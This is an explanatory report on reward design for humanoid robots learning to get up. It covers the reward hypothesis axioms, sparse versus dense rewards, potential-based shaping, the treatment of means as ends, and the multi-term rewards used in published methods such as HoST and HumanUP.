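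Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, make this precise. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. Because chance affects what happens, the preferences also have to cover lotteries, such as a 90 per cent chance of getting up and a 10 per cent chance of falling. They ask when a Markov reward function, one that depends only on the latest step, can express these preferences. They prove that it can if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

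1. **Completeness.** For any two lotteries, the designer prefers one or is indifferent. Having no opinion is not allowed.
2. **Transitivity.** A designer who prefers standing to kneeling and kneeling to lying must prefer standing to lying.
3. **Independence.** If the designer prefers A to B, they must also prefer a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C.
4. **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. A designer who wants the robot up faster but would accept no risk at all of its falling on a child violates this axiom.
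5. **Temporal γ-indifference.** Adding the same step t to the start of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on t.

The first four are the standard axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory, and they guarantee that a number u can represent the value of each history. The reward for a step could then be the amount by which that step increases u, but calculating it might require a record of everything that had happened so far. The fifth axiom removes this need. In symbols, for histories A and B,

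u(t followed by A) − u(t followed by B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

Let B be the empty history, with a value of zero, and let r(t) be the value of the step t on its own. The equation becomes

u(t followed by A) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(A)

This is the ordinary discounted return, except that the discount can vary from step to step. The theorem has been proved, and a computer can check a version written in the proof language Lean. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the single fixed discount in most training code will be enough.

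A simple requirement about standing violates the fifth axiom. Suppose the designer's only goal is for the robot to stand for three steps in a row. Let S be a step standing and L a step lying. The histories SS and LL are equally worthless. Adding S to the start of each gives SSS, which succeeds, and SLL, which fails. The difference in value goes from 0 to 1, but multiplying 0 by any factor γ still gives 0. A reward of 1 for every standing step only approximates this goal, because it ranks SSLSS, which fails, above SSSLL, which succeeds.

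The designer can solve this by adding a counter that tracks how many steps in a row the robot has stood, up to three. The reward function then gives 1 on the step when the counter reaches three. Bowling and colleagues allow for such additions by letting the reward depend on information that the designer has but the robot may not.

### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

Abel and colleagues define a task by the behaviour wanted, as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. For each definition, they prove that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward function can express. In one example, a robot on a grid must always move in the same direction, and any of the four directions is acceptable.

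Another of their examples can be adapted to the standing robot. Suppose the robot gets up in two stages, sitting up and then rising, and pushes off with one hand at each stage. To spread the wear, the designer wants it to use a different hand for each stage. Let a(left) and a(right) be the rewards for using each hand to sit up, and b(left) and b(right) the rewards for using each hand to rise.

| Plan | Return | Acceptable? |
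|---|---|---|
| Left, then right | a(left) + b(right) | Yes |
| Right, then left | a(right) + b(left) | Yes |
| Left both times | a(left) + b(left) | No |
| Right both times | a(right) + b(right) | No |

Whatever the four rewards are, the returns of the two acceptable plans add up to the same total as those of the two unacceptable plans, so the acceptable plans cannot both earn more than both unacceptable ones. Memory again solves the problem, because if the state records which hand the robot used to sit up, the reward function can give 1 for using the other hand to rise.

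Abel and colleagues also describe a task in which the acceptable and unacceptable policies differ only in a state that the system never reaches. The robot with locked joints is a practical example. If nothing pushes the robot during training, a policy that would recover from a push and one that would topple can earn identical returns, and no reward function can distinguish them. The designer has to change the environment by pushing the robot, so that the two policies behave differently.

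To find out how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small artificial worlds, typically with four states and three actions, and used an algorithm to test whether each set had a suitable reward function. In nearly every setting, some sets did not. The share that did fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets are unlikely to resemble human goals, though, so these results don't show how often a real designer would face this problem. The algorithm is also impractical for a humanoid because the designer must specify which policies are acceptable, and even a world with four states and three actions has 3⁴ = 81 policies that choose one fixed action in each state.

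Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments even when no single function works in all of them. The designer may therefore need to know where the robot will be used, including what furniture is there, before writing its reward.

### Limits and trade-offs

Some critics of the reward hypothesis deny that goals must satisfy the axioms. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward function can't encode a goal whose parts are incomparable or have no common measure. A designer who refuses to measure the value of a child's safety in seconds of standing time may have such a goal.

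Limits on average damage can also conflict with the axioms. Suppose the designer wants the robot to get up quickly while keeping expected damage to the floor at or below 5 units. A careful method scores 4 for speed and causes 4 units of damage, while a violent one scores 10 and causes 8. The designer chooses the careful method because the violent one exceeds the limit. Now suppose that in half of all episodes the robot stays on the floor, scoring 0 and causing no damage. Expected damage falls to 2 units for the careful method and 4 for the violent one. Both are now within the limit, so the designer switches to the violent method, which is faster. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give another example of the same kind.

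The reversal looks more like a flaw in the designer's rule than in the axiom, since the violent method does the same damage every time the robot uses it. A limit on damage in each episode would avoid the reversal. But if the designer would accept no chance of exceeding that limit, the rule violates the continuity axiom instead.

Using several reward numbers gives the designer more freedom. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that, for any set of deterministic policies (those without randomness), some set of reward dimensions can characterise it. For the two-handed robot, the designer could count left-hand and right-hand pushes separately and require at least one of each. Bowling and colleagues note that this extra expressive power requires violating at least one of their axioms.

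### How much of the trouble this explains

These theorems explain little of what goes wrong with a reward for head height. A Markov reward function can describe standing much better than any of the three formulas compared earlier. For instance, it could give 1 when all of the following are true, and 0 otherwise:

- the feet carry at least 95 per cent of the robot's weight;
- no other part of the body touches anything;
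- the torso is within 26 degrees of vertical;
- the head is at least 1.3 metres above the soles of the feet.

Of the seven postures in the earlier comparison, this rule accepts standing on the floor, on tiptoe and on the box. It rejects the jump, the lean against the wall and both kinds of kneeling. This matches a person's judgement except perhaps about the wall, where the designer has to decide whether leaning counts as standing. The rule needs no memory, and a simulator can supply all the measurements. With a counter, the rule could also require a minimum duration, and if the robot were pushed during training, it would reward the ability to recover.

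The reward for head height gives a high score to kneeling on a box because its designer left out the feet, which they could have included. The new rule also leaves things out. A robot could slam its hands into the floor, crack a tile, overheat its motors and still receive 1 for every step once it was up. The designer could add terms for impact and motor temperature, but only after realising that they cared about them.

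## Why designers reward something other than success

A robot trained on the four-part rule for standing would receive a reward of 1 for each time step on which it stands and 0 otherwise. If it starts on its back and moves at random, it would almost never receive the 1, so it would have little to learn from.

### Sparse and dense rewards

Researchers call a reward *sparse* if the learner receives it only on success, and *dense* if it varies at nearly every step. Suppose that getting up takes five movements in the right order, and an untrained robot has a 1 in 20 chance of making each one at the right moment. It would then get up once in 3.2 million attempts on average. A simulator running 2,000 copies of the robot, as Pupper's does, would average one success for every 1,600 attempts by each copy.

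If the robot is rewarded only for standing, a policy gradient method can't improve the policy until the robot first stands, because every return before then equals the average. A robot that gets to its knees scores the same as one that only twitches.

If the reward is head height, a robot that lifts its shoulders off the floor scores higher than one that lies flat, so training makes that lift more likely before the robot has ever stood. If each of the five movements raised the head, the robot could learn them one after another, in about 20 attempts each, or 100 in all. Real training takes far more than 100 attempts because every movement needs many repetitions, but the difference between 100 and 3.2 million is the main argument for dense rewards.

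*Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compares getting up with walking. A reward for forward speed shows within a few tens of simulation steps whether a walking robot is making progress. When a robot gets up, many parts of its body first have to move the wrong way, and the torso may tilt down for seconds before it comes up. He and colleagues call the rewards for getting up sparse. Theirs include terms for height, uprightness and the force on the feet, which can change at every step but still give little help with the next movement.

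Huang and colleagues had the same difficulty with HoST. Their reward for head height falls to 0.1 at one metre below the target, whereas the Control Suite's falls to that level at 0.35 metres below. Raising the head from 0.1 to 0.3 metres therefore increases this part of the reward from about 0.15 to 0.32. Even so, random movement rarely took the simulated robot from lying to stable kneeling.

To help the robot learn to stand, Huang and colleagues pulled it upwards with a force of 200 newtons, more than half its weight, whenever its trunk was nearly vertical. Each time the robot's head reached a target height by the end of an episode, they reduced the force by 20 newtons, until the robot got up unaided. Without the force, the robot learned to stand only from a platform that already supported its trunk, and failed from the ground, the slope and the wall. They also tried replacing the force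 with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, but the robot never succeeded on the slope or against the wall.

He and colleagues sped up early training by starting some episodes with the robot already standing. Like the pulling force, this changes the robot's practice conditions, bringing it closer to success without rewarding it for anything else. A designer who can provide such help has less need for a proxy.

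### Measurements that exist only in the simulator

Height is also convenient because a simulator tracks the position of every part of the body. Huang and colleagues could reward height even though their physical robot can't measure it, because the reward function is used only in training. The finished policy chooses its actions using information available on the physical robot: the robot's tilt, turning speed, joint positions and joint speeds, the policy's last action, and a setting that limits the robot's movements.

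The researchers had no height reading to show when the physical robot had finished getting up, so they compared how smoothly it moved over the first two seconds after it began.

In simulation, a designer can reward things that would be hard to measure in a laboratory, such as the exact position of the robot's centre of mass. But a simulator has no ready-made variable for whether the robot looks steady or would worry a bystander, so these are easier to leave out of the reward.

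### The pull of sitting

A dense reward also pays for postures that fall short of the goal. *Plan Online, Learn Offline* (2018) describes this problem in a task where a simulated humanoid starts on its back and has to raise its root, the reference point of its body, to 1.1 metres. The paper gives a dense and a sparse reward for the same task, where z is the height of the root:

| Height of root | Dense reward | Sparse reward |
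|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.1 m | 1 − (1.1 − z) | 0 |
| Above 1.1 m | 1 | 1 |

According to the paper, the difficulty under the dense reward is giving up the immediate reward for sitting to get the later reward for standing. The humanoid in these experiments chooses its movements by simulating possible continuations a short way ahead. When it looked ahead only briefly, it sat up quickly but couldn't find the sequence of movements needed to stand.

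The full method looks 64 steps ahead, about half a second, and adds a learned estimate of the reward available after that. With this estimate, the humanoid stood up consistently after 96 seconds of simulated experience. It had sat before because the planner didn't look far enough ahead. The same dense reward function had already favoured standing, since a robot at full height gets 1 per step and a sitting one gets less, so the reward was not misspecified by the definition that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use.

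A learner that considers reward over the whole episode may also prefer to sit if trying to stand is risky. Suppose a robot's reward is the height of its head, with no discount, and an episode lasts 100 steps. Its head is at 0.8 metres when it sits and 1.6 metres when it stands. To try to stand, the robot first has to lean forward and gather its legs under it, which puts its head at 0.6 metres for 10 steps. It then either stands for the remaining 90 steps or falls and lies with its head at 0.2 metres.

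| Behaviour | Calculation | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Sits throughout | 100 × 0.8 | 80 |
| Tries to stand and succeeds | 10 × 0.6 + 90 × 1.6 | 150 |
| Tries to stand and falls | 10 × 0.6 + 90 × 0.2 | 24 |

If attempts succeed 40 per cent of the time, the expected return from trying is 0.4 × 150 + 0.6 × 24 = 74.4. This is less than the 80 from sitting, so a robot that maximises expected return will sit. The two options break even when the chance of success p satisfies 24 + 126p = 80, so p is about 44 per cent.

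A sparse reward of 1 for each standing step and 0 otherwise would give 0 for sitting and an expected 36 for trying to stand. Trying would still have the higher expected reward if the robot succeeded only once in a hundred attempts. The sparse reward therefore ranks these behaviours as the designer would, but the dense reward makes it easier for the robot to learn anything at all.

The chance of success also depends on practice. If training could raise it to 90 per cent, an attempt would earn 137.4 on average, and the best policy under a head-height reward would be to stand. But early attempts nearly always fail and earn about 24, so training makes attempts less frequent before the robot has improved. A proxy can therefore rank the finished behaviours correctly even though training on it makes the better one less likely.

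Lengthening the episode to 1,000 steps only lowers the break-even chance to 43 per cent, because a robot that falls also spends longer on the floor. Whether the robot can recover matters much more. If it could sit up again 10 steps after a fall, a failed attempt would earn 72 in the original 100-step episode, and trying would be worthwhile at any chance of success above about 10 per cent.

The designer can also reduce the incentive to sit by making the reward rise more steeply with height. The next table applies the same calculation to powers of head height. Its last column shows the reward gained by raising the head from 0.2 to 0.4 metres, as a share of the reward for standing.

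| Reward per step | Chance of success at which trying breaks even | Gain from the first 20 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 44% | 12.5% |
| Height squared | 25% | 4.7% |
| Height to the fourth power | 7% | 0.4% |
| 1 for standing, otherwise 0 | 0% | 0% |

A steeper reward makes the robot more likely to risk standing, but it also gives the learner a weaker signal when the head first lifts. The Control Suite's height factor is near the bottom of this table.

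### Shaping that leaves the goal alone

Designers often keep a reward for the goal and add another to guide learning, a practice called reward shaping. A carelessly chosen addition can change which policy is best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes a form of shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged.

The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. For the standing robot this could be the height of the head. Whenever the robot moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward

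F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the same discount factor that the learner uses. The ordinary reward, such as 1 for each standing step, stays in place. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares the potential to a landscape laid over the states, in which each move earns the discounted change in elevation.

To see why this works, set γ to 1 and suppose that the head goes from 0.2 metres to 0.8, down to 0.6 and up to 1.6. The extra rewards are 0.6, −0.2 and 1.0, which add up to 1.4. This is simply the last height minus the first, because every height in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. A sum that cancels in this way is said to telescope. With a discount, the extra rewards over n steps add up to

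[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the task never ends, γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks towards zero. This leaves only −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the robot started, not on what it did. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, so the policies' ranking stays the same.

Potential-based shaping differs from rewarding upward movement alone. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 0.2 for raising its head from 0.6 to 0.8 metres and loses nothing for lowering it again. If each bob takes two steps, 100 steps of bobbing earn 10, while getting up from the floor once and staying up earns only 1.4. Under potential-based shaping with γ = 1, each descent subtracts as much reward as the rise added, so a bob earns nothing. With γ below 1, a bob earns the same as staying at the lower height for two steps.

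He et al. include a reward term that encourages a continuous increase in height. A robot could collect this reward repeatedly by bobbing up and down, unless the reward function penalizes descents or other terms outweigh this one. They also reward closeness to standing height, and in simulation their trained robot got up in less than a second, so it evidently didn't just bob.

Shaping also removes the incentive to sit that appeared in the earlier calculation. Suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 for each standing step and uses head height as the potential. Sitting and trying to stand then receive the same total from shaping, provided the code handles the end of the episode correctly. An attempt with even a 1 per cent chance of success therefore has a higher expected return than sitting, and the robot still gets an immediate signal when its head rises.

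### Conditions on the guarantee

Each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that no later step can subtract the potential of an episode's last state, so the designer has to set it to zero. Otherwise the shaping can change the best policy, as *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) also notes.

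For example, suppose the potential is ten times the height of the head and γ is 1. A robot that stands until the end with its head at 1.6 metres has a final potential of 16. If it jumps 0.3 metres on the last step, its final potential rises to 19 but it loses the reward of 1 for standing on that step, so its total reward increases by 2. If the code sets the final potential to zero, the jump reduces the total reward by 1.

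Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the guarantee also assumes the potential stays fixed during training. Even when the guarantee holds, shaping doesn't correct a flawed original reward, because it preserves the best policy for that reward. If the designer starts with uncapped head height and adds shaping, the robot is still rewarded for standing on tiptoe or jumping.

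Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless the designer knows more about the environment, any other kind of change can make a worse policy optimal, apart from multiplying the whole reward by a positive number or adding a constant. A direct reward for height may still work well for a particular robot on a particular floor, but the designer has to check.

Shaping adds the same constant to every policy's return, but it helps a robot learn when the algorithm judges individual actions by estimating the reward still to come. It doesn't help the simplest policy gradient method, which compares the returns of whole episodes. If every episode starts in the same state and the final potential is zero, shaping changes every return and their average by the same amount, so the comparison stays the same.

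Wiewiora made this precise for Q-learning, an algorithm that stores an estimate, or Q-value, of the future reward from each action in each state. He compared a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with Q-values higher by Φ(s). Given the same experience, both make identical updates. They also choose actions with the same probabilities if those probabilities depend only on the differences between the Q-values in each state.

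Using head height as a potential is therefore like giving the robot an initial guess that states where its head is high have good prospects. If the robot finds that crouching lower leads to standing sooner, its estimates change and the guess loses its influence. Experience can't correct a direct reward for height this way, because the reward defines what the robot estimates.

The theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the same, but with a bad guess the robot may take too long to find it. Wiewiora notes that when Q-values start too low, a learner may need time that grows exponentially with the number of states and actions to reach the goal for the first time. If the environment has no randomness, starting with optimistic values reduces this to polynomial time.

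### A test on a running humanoid

In their original paper, Ng and colleagues reported that well-chosen potentials can greatly reduce learning time. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023), Jeon, Heim and colleagues taught a simulated humanoid to run and found that potential-based rewards sped up learning only marginally. They pointed out that most earlier studies reporting faster learning used grid worlds or simple machines.

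Jeon and colleagues compared three versions of the same task. The first had only the basic rewards, mainly for moving and turning at the commanded speeds. The second added direct rewards for an upright body, a body height of 0.6 metres and well-aligned legs. The third used the same three measurements as potentials. They trained each version ten times and compared the results on the basic rewards alone.

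| Version | Variance of the result across ten runs | Average body height |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rewards only | 2.025 | Not reported |
| With direct shaping | 1.905 | 0.596 m |
| With potential-based shaping | 0.946 | 0.639 m |

The version with potential-based shaping also scored slightly higher than the others, but its main advantage was easier tuning. When Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each shaping term from a tenth to ten times its original value, performance changed far less with potentials than with direct rewards. A large direct reward for staying upright was especially harmful, because a running robot's torso naturally leans and sways.

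The two kinds of shaping led to different body heights. The direct reward rewarded a height of 0.6 metres at every step, and the robot ran almost exactly at that height. The potential used the same target, but the robot ran about 4 centimetres higher. This roughly matches the theory that a potential should guide the robot early on without holding it to the designer's guess about the best height.

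Jeon and colleagues did give up the formal guarantee. Training was unstable when they discounted the shaping term, so they used Φ(s′) − Φ(s) there, while the learning algorithm kept its discount of 0.99. The change is small, as rearranging the terms shows:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The part in square brackets is true potential-based shaping. The rest is a direct reward for Φ with a weight of 0.01. The height term in the version with direct shaping had a weight of 2, which is 200 times as large.

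These results apply only partly to a robot that has to get up. Episodes in this experiment ended if the robot tipped too far, so it never had to get up from the floor, which is where guidance matters most. The speed advantage could be larger for that task, or the wrong potential could do more harm, because the robot sometimes has to lower its head to get up.

### Means treated as ends

Sitting up is useful because it leads to standing. Philosophers call such a goal instrumental, and a goal wanted for its own sake terminal. A designer who rewards height directly rewards sitting up as though it were a terminal goal. In their 1998 textbook on reinforcement learning, Sutton and Barto advised designers not to use the reward to tell a learner how to do a task, because the learner might achieve the subgoals without achieving the real goal.

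*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows with a small example that rewarding useful steps as if they were goals can produce the worst possible behaviour. The example has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay".

| State | True reward per step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | "Move" leads to the instrumental goal with a small probability ε; otherwise the learner remains here |
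| Instrumental goal | −1 | "Move" leads to the terminal goal; "stay" keeps the learner here |
| Terminal goal | M, a large number | The learner returns to the common state |

Suppose the robot shows visitors how it stands up. The common state is lying on the floor, the instrumental goal is a crouch that strains the motors, and the terminal goal is standing. Once the robot is standing, an attendant lays it down for the next demonstration. Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01.

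The best policy always chooses "move". On average, the robot spends 100 steps on the floor, one step crouching and one step standing, and earns 99 over the 102 steps, or 0.97 per step. The worst policy gets into the crouch and stays there forever, earning −1 per step.

Now suppose the proxy matches the true reward except that it gives 5 for crouching, compared with 100 for standing. The robot can earn 5 per step by crouching at every step, while repeatedly getting up earns 105 per 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step. Training on the proxy therefore favours crouching permanently, which is the worst policy under the true reward. With these numbers, any proxy reward for crouching above about 0.99 has the same effect.

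Marklund and colleagues define the mistake in terms of a state's value, V\*, which measures how much reward the learner can expect from that state onwards under the best policy, relative to the long-run average. The crouch has a negative reward but a high value, because standing is one step away. A proxy r̂ conflates reward and value if, apart from its scale and an added constant, it equals

(1 − β)r + βV\*

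where r is the true reward and β, the degree of conflation, is above 0 and at most 1. In the demonstration example, a β of just over 0.02 is enough to make the permanent crouch the best policy under the proxy.

Their first theorem generalises this within the three-state example. However small the degree of conflation, if M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that maximises the proxy earns a true average of −1. The proof uses ε below β/3 and M above 9/β², so M must be over 900 for β = 0.1 and over 90,000 for β = 0.01. These conditions are stricter than necessary, but they show that a smaller error needs a more extreme environment to have the same effect.

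The theorem is consistent with the one about shaping. A designer who knew V\* could use it as a potential without changing the best policy, but adding even a small multiple of V\* directly to the reward could make the best policy the worst. A potential gives the robot a reward once for reaching the crouch and subtracts it when the robot leaves or falls, whereas a direct reward is added again for every step the robot stays there.

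Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment sensitive to this mistake:

- some states give high reward, but the learner can't visit them often;
- some states have high value and the learner can visit them often, but their reward is well below average.

The ordinary standing task lacks the first property, because a robot that has stood up can stay standing and collect the reward at every step. The earlier robot preferred sitting because it might fall, which is a different problem. But a designer can easily create the first property by ending the episode as soon as the robot stands. Suppose the robot earns its head height in metres at each step, plus a bonus for standing. Sitting for 100 steps at 0.8 metres earns 80, while standing after 10 steps at 0.6 metres earns 6 plus the bonus. If the bonus is less than 74, even a robot that never falls earns more by sitting.

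The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general one to future work. They also say their definition of conflation is probably too restrictive for real settings, where a proxy is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. They point to a similar result in practice, where an Atari agent with a learned reward stayed at the top of a ladder instead of finishing the level. This supports their account of the mechanism but doesn't show how often it occurs.

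### Conflation in learned rewards

Learned reward functions, like hand-written ones, can treat a means to a goal as the goal itself. In a common method of learning them, people choose between short clips of behaviour, and the computer finds rewards that would explain their choices. The usual version assumes that people consider only the rewards within each clip.

Suppose one clip shows the robot rolling onto its front and another shows it lying still on its back. The robot isn't standing in either clip, but a person may prefer the first because rolling over is a good way to start getting up. The computer then assigns a higher reward to lying face down. The person's choice is sensible, and the error comes from a wrong assumption about why they preferred that clip.

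Marklund and colleagues model such a person as adding the value of a clip's final state to the rewards within it. They prove that the learned reward then equals the value function plus a constant, which is complete conflation (β = 1). They assume that each comparison shows two single moves from the same state, that the comparisons link all the states together, and that the computer has unlimited data. In the demonstration example, a robot trained on the learned reward would crouch for ever even if standing were worth only 1.02 instead of 100. With longer clips, the learned reward becomes a mixture of reward and value.

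A different measure of progress avoids this in theory. The *advantage* of an action is its value minus the value of the best action in the same state, so the best action has an advantage of 0 and worse actions have negative advantages. Crouching for another step when the robot could stand would have a negative advantage, however promising the crouch was. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2024 paper in which Knox and others note that using the exact advantage as a reward preserves the best policies. This follows from the shaping theorem, because the advantage is the expected true reward plus a shaping term with the value function as its potential. But when Knox and colleagues trained agents on learned rewards that only approximated the advantage, the agents performed poorly.

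## Adding terms until a real robot stands properly

A reward for height can teach a simulated robot to get up, but the robot may do it by flinging itself off the floor. Engineers who want a motion that physical motors can survive add more reward terms, limit the robot's movements or change how it practises. Published reward functions for getting up range from four or five terms to 27, and many of the added terms correct a particular fault.

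### Four terms for an animated figure

In *Learning to Get Up* (2022), Tao, Gou and colleagues trained a simulated human figure for computer animation. The figure was about 1.5 metres tall and began each episode by falling limp to the floor, so it had to get up from whatever posture it landed in. The reward multiplies four factors, all built with the Control Suite's tolerance function.

| Factor | Condition for the full value | Purpose |
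|---|---|---|
| Head height | Head at 1.55 m or higher | Get up |
| Straight torso | Torso within about 26 degrees of vertical | Stand upright |
| Horizontal speed | At most 0.3 m/s in each direction | Stop the figure from earning reward by walking or running |
| Foot spacing | Feet at most 0.9 m apart | Avoid widely split feet, which look unnatural |

The torso factor applies only when the centre of mass is above 0.5 metres, so the figure can roll and bend freely near the floor. This threshold creates a sudden step in the reward. If the factor falls off linearly, as it does in the Control Suite, a figure on its hands and feet with a horizontal back loses nearly half its reward as its centre of mass rises past 0.5 metres.

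The height threshold is also slightly too high for the body. With the head at 1.45 metres, the height factor is 0.85, so the figure could get more reward by rising on tiptoe.

With full-strength motors, the figure learned to get up in an abrupt, unnatural way. Tao and colleagues tried to make the movement smoother by changing the reward. A penalty on energy use had almost no effect. A penalty on fast joint movement did little at a low weight and made training unstable at a high one. Changing these weights gradually during training didn't clearly help either.

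They had more success by weakening the figure. Whenever the policy scored well enough in tests, they multiplied the figure's joint torque limits by 0.95. Ten reductions leave about 60 per cent of the original strength, and training ended below that level on average. Starting with weak motors usually failed because the figure got stuck in some form of kneeling. It first needed enough strength to find a way up, and could then learn to get up with less.

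The final stage rewarded a second policy for following the recorded motion at a slower speed, down to a fifth of the original. Tao and colleagues judged by eye that the results were more natural and concluded that careful reward design was not enough to produce weak, slow movements.

### A robot that keeps jumping

He and colleagues later applied the same rewards to a simulated Unitree G1 and compared the result with their own method, HumanUP. An attempt counted as a success if the robot's head was at least 1.1 metres high at the end. These are the results from a face-down start:

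| Method | Success | Jitter in the actions | Energy measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards from *Learning to Get Up* | 98.99% | 11.73 | 1,015 |
| HumanUP | 92.10% | 0.39 | 70 |

The older rewards had the higher success rate, but the robot's joints shook continually and it kept jumping after it got up. He et al. considered this motion too unstable and unsafe to try on a physical robot.

Like the Control Suite's reward, this one ignores vertical speed. If the height threshold stayed at 1.55 metres, jumping would even have raised the reward, since the G1 is only 1.32 metres tall. Tao and colleagues had designed the reward for animation, where a violent landing does no damage.

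### Three stages and four groups

HoST, the method of Huang and colleagues, uses 27 reward terms to train the same model of robot. It divides getting up into three stages according to the height of the robot's base:

1. **Righting the body**, below 0.45 metres.
2. **Rising**, from 0.45 to 0.65 metres.
3. **Standing**, above 0.65 metres.

Some terms apply only in the later stages. For example, the robot earns reward for keeping its shins near vertical only after its base rises above 0.45 metres. This reward would be unhelpful while the robot is on the floor, where it has to kneel and fold its legs.

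The terms also belong to four groups, each with its own weight.

| Group | Weight | Examples | Reason for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 2.5 | High head, upright base | Get the robot up |
| Style | 1 | Feet flat and not too far apart, no extreme twisting of the waist or hips | Control how it gets up |
| Regularisation | 0.1 | Low torque, low power, no abrupt changes of action | Keep the motion gentle |
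| Post-task | 1 | Base level, still and at a set height, upper body in a set posture | Keep it standing steadily afterwards |

The post-task group is needed because the head-height term reaches its maximum at 1 metre. Above that height, a robot that sways or jumps earns the same reward from this term as one that stands still. The post-task term for base height decreases as the base moves above or below its target height. At the top of a jump that lifts the base 20 centimetres too high, the robot gets 45 per cent of that term's maximum.

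One style term rewards the robot for keeping its base roughly above its feet, which approximates the balance condition in the definition of standing. But no term requires the feet to carry the robot's full weight, so a robot leaning on a wall could still score well.

### One critic or several

With this many terms, whether the robot learns at all can depend on how the algorithm combines them. Many policy gradient methods compare each return with an estimate from a second network, called a critic, instead of with an average. The critic learns to predict the return the robot can expect from its current state.

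The usual approach adds all the rewards together and trains one critic on the total. HoST trains a separate critic for each of the four groups of rewards. It compares each group's results with its critic's estimate, divides the differences by their typical spread, and only then applies the weights.

Suppose the differences are typically about 0.5 for the task group and 20 for the style group. With the weights applied directly, the task contributes 1.25 and style contributes 20, so the algorithm mostly learns about style. Dividing by the spread makes both differences about 1, so the task counts 2.5 times as much as style.

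When Huang and colleagues used a single critic with the same reward functions, the simulated robot never succeeded on any surface. With several critics, it succeeded in 99.5 per cent of attempts on flat ground and 94.2 per cent from a wall. The comparison may exaggerate the advantage, because a single critic might have done better with different weights.

Dividing by the spread also changes what the weights mean. If the spread of the style results halves during training, each unit of style reward counts twice as much, although its listed weight is still 1. The policy therefore doesn't simply maximise the weighted sum in the reward table.

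### What the reward did not supply

HoST also restricts the robot's actions. It multiplies each action by a number that starts at 1 and falls by 0.02 whenever the robot's head reaches a target height by the end of an episode, down to a minimum of 0.25. As with the weakening motors in *Learning to Get Up*, the robot can use large movements to discover how to get up, and then must do so with smaller ones. Without this limit, the robot moved far more violently, as the earlier jerkiness scores show.

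HoST's smoothness regularisation works differently again. It adds a penalty to the training of the networks if two nearly identical states lead to very different actions. The penalty is not part of the reward, so it doesn't appear in the return. Huang and colleagues tested its effect on the physical robot with five attempts in each setting:

| Starting position | Without smoothness regularisation | With it |
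|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Platform | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Wall | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Slope | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Total | 11 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The numbers are small, but the difference on the slope is hard to explain by chance. Testing only on flat ground would not have revealed the problem.

Between episodes, the researchers also changed the simulated robot's trunk mass, the friction of the floor and the delay before the motors responded, so that the policy wouldn't depend on one exact version of the physics. The physical robot later got up in all three attempts with a 10-kilogram load, and in two of three with 12 kilograms.

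So HoST's success on a physical robot came partly from its limits and training aids, including the upward pulling force described earlier. Someone who copied only its reward function would leave out these parts of the method.

A designer could write a limit as a reward term by attaching an enormous penalty to every action beyond it, but the robot would have to learn to avoid the penalty, whereas a limit works from the first step of training. Strict limits can also make the robot less successful. HumanUP uses a mild penalty to encourage the left and right sides of the body to move alike. When He and colleagues instead forced the two sides to match exactly, success from a face-down start fell from 92 to 67 per cent.

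### Find a way up, then refine it

HumanUP separates finding a way to get up from making it safe. In the first stage, a policy learns from the rewards described earlier, with only very weak penalties for rough movement. In the second stage, another policy learns under much stronger penalties to follow the resulting motion, which is slowed down to take eight seconds instead of less than one.

Both stages are necessary. When He and colleagues applied all the rewards and penalties at once, the robot never learned to get up. When they stopped training after the first stage, it succeeded from its back in only 25 per cent of tests, which included starting postures it hadn't practised.

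On six real surfaces, including snow and wet grass, the full method got the physical robot up from its back in 78.3 per cent of trials, compared with 41.7 per cent for the manufacturer's controller. The robot sometimes raised a hand unnaturally for balance, which He and colleagues give as an example of a reward that doesn't fully specify the task. Whether this is a fault depends on whether the designer wanted the robot just to stand or to stand like a person.

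### One reward for seven bodies

In *Learning to Get Up Across Morphologies*, Spraggett (2025) trained one policy for seven simulated humanoids using a single five-term reward. The two largest terms reward head height and an upright torso, and three small ones discourage fast movement, abrupt changes of action and self-collision. The torso term applies only when the head is more than 0.4 metres above the feet, because Spraggett expected it to hinder exploration near the floor.

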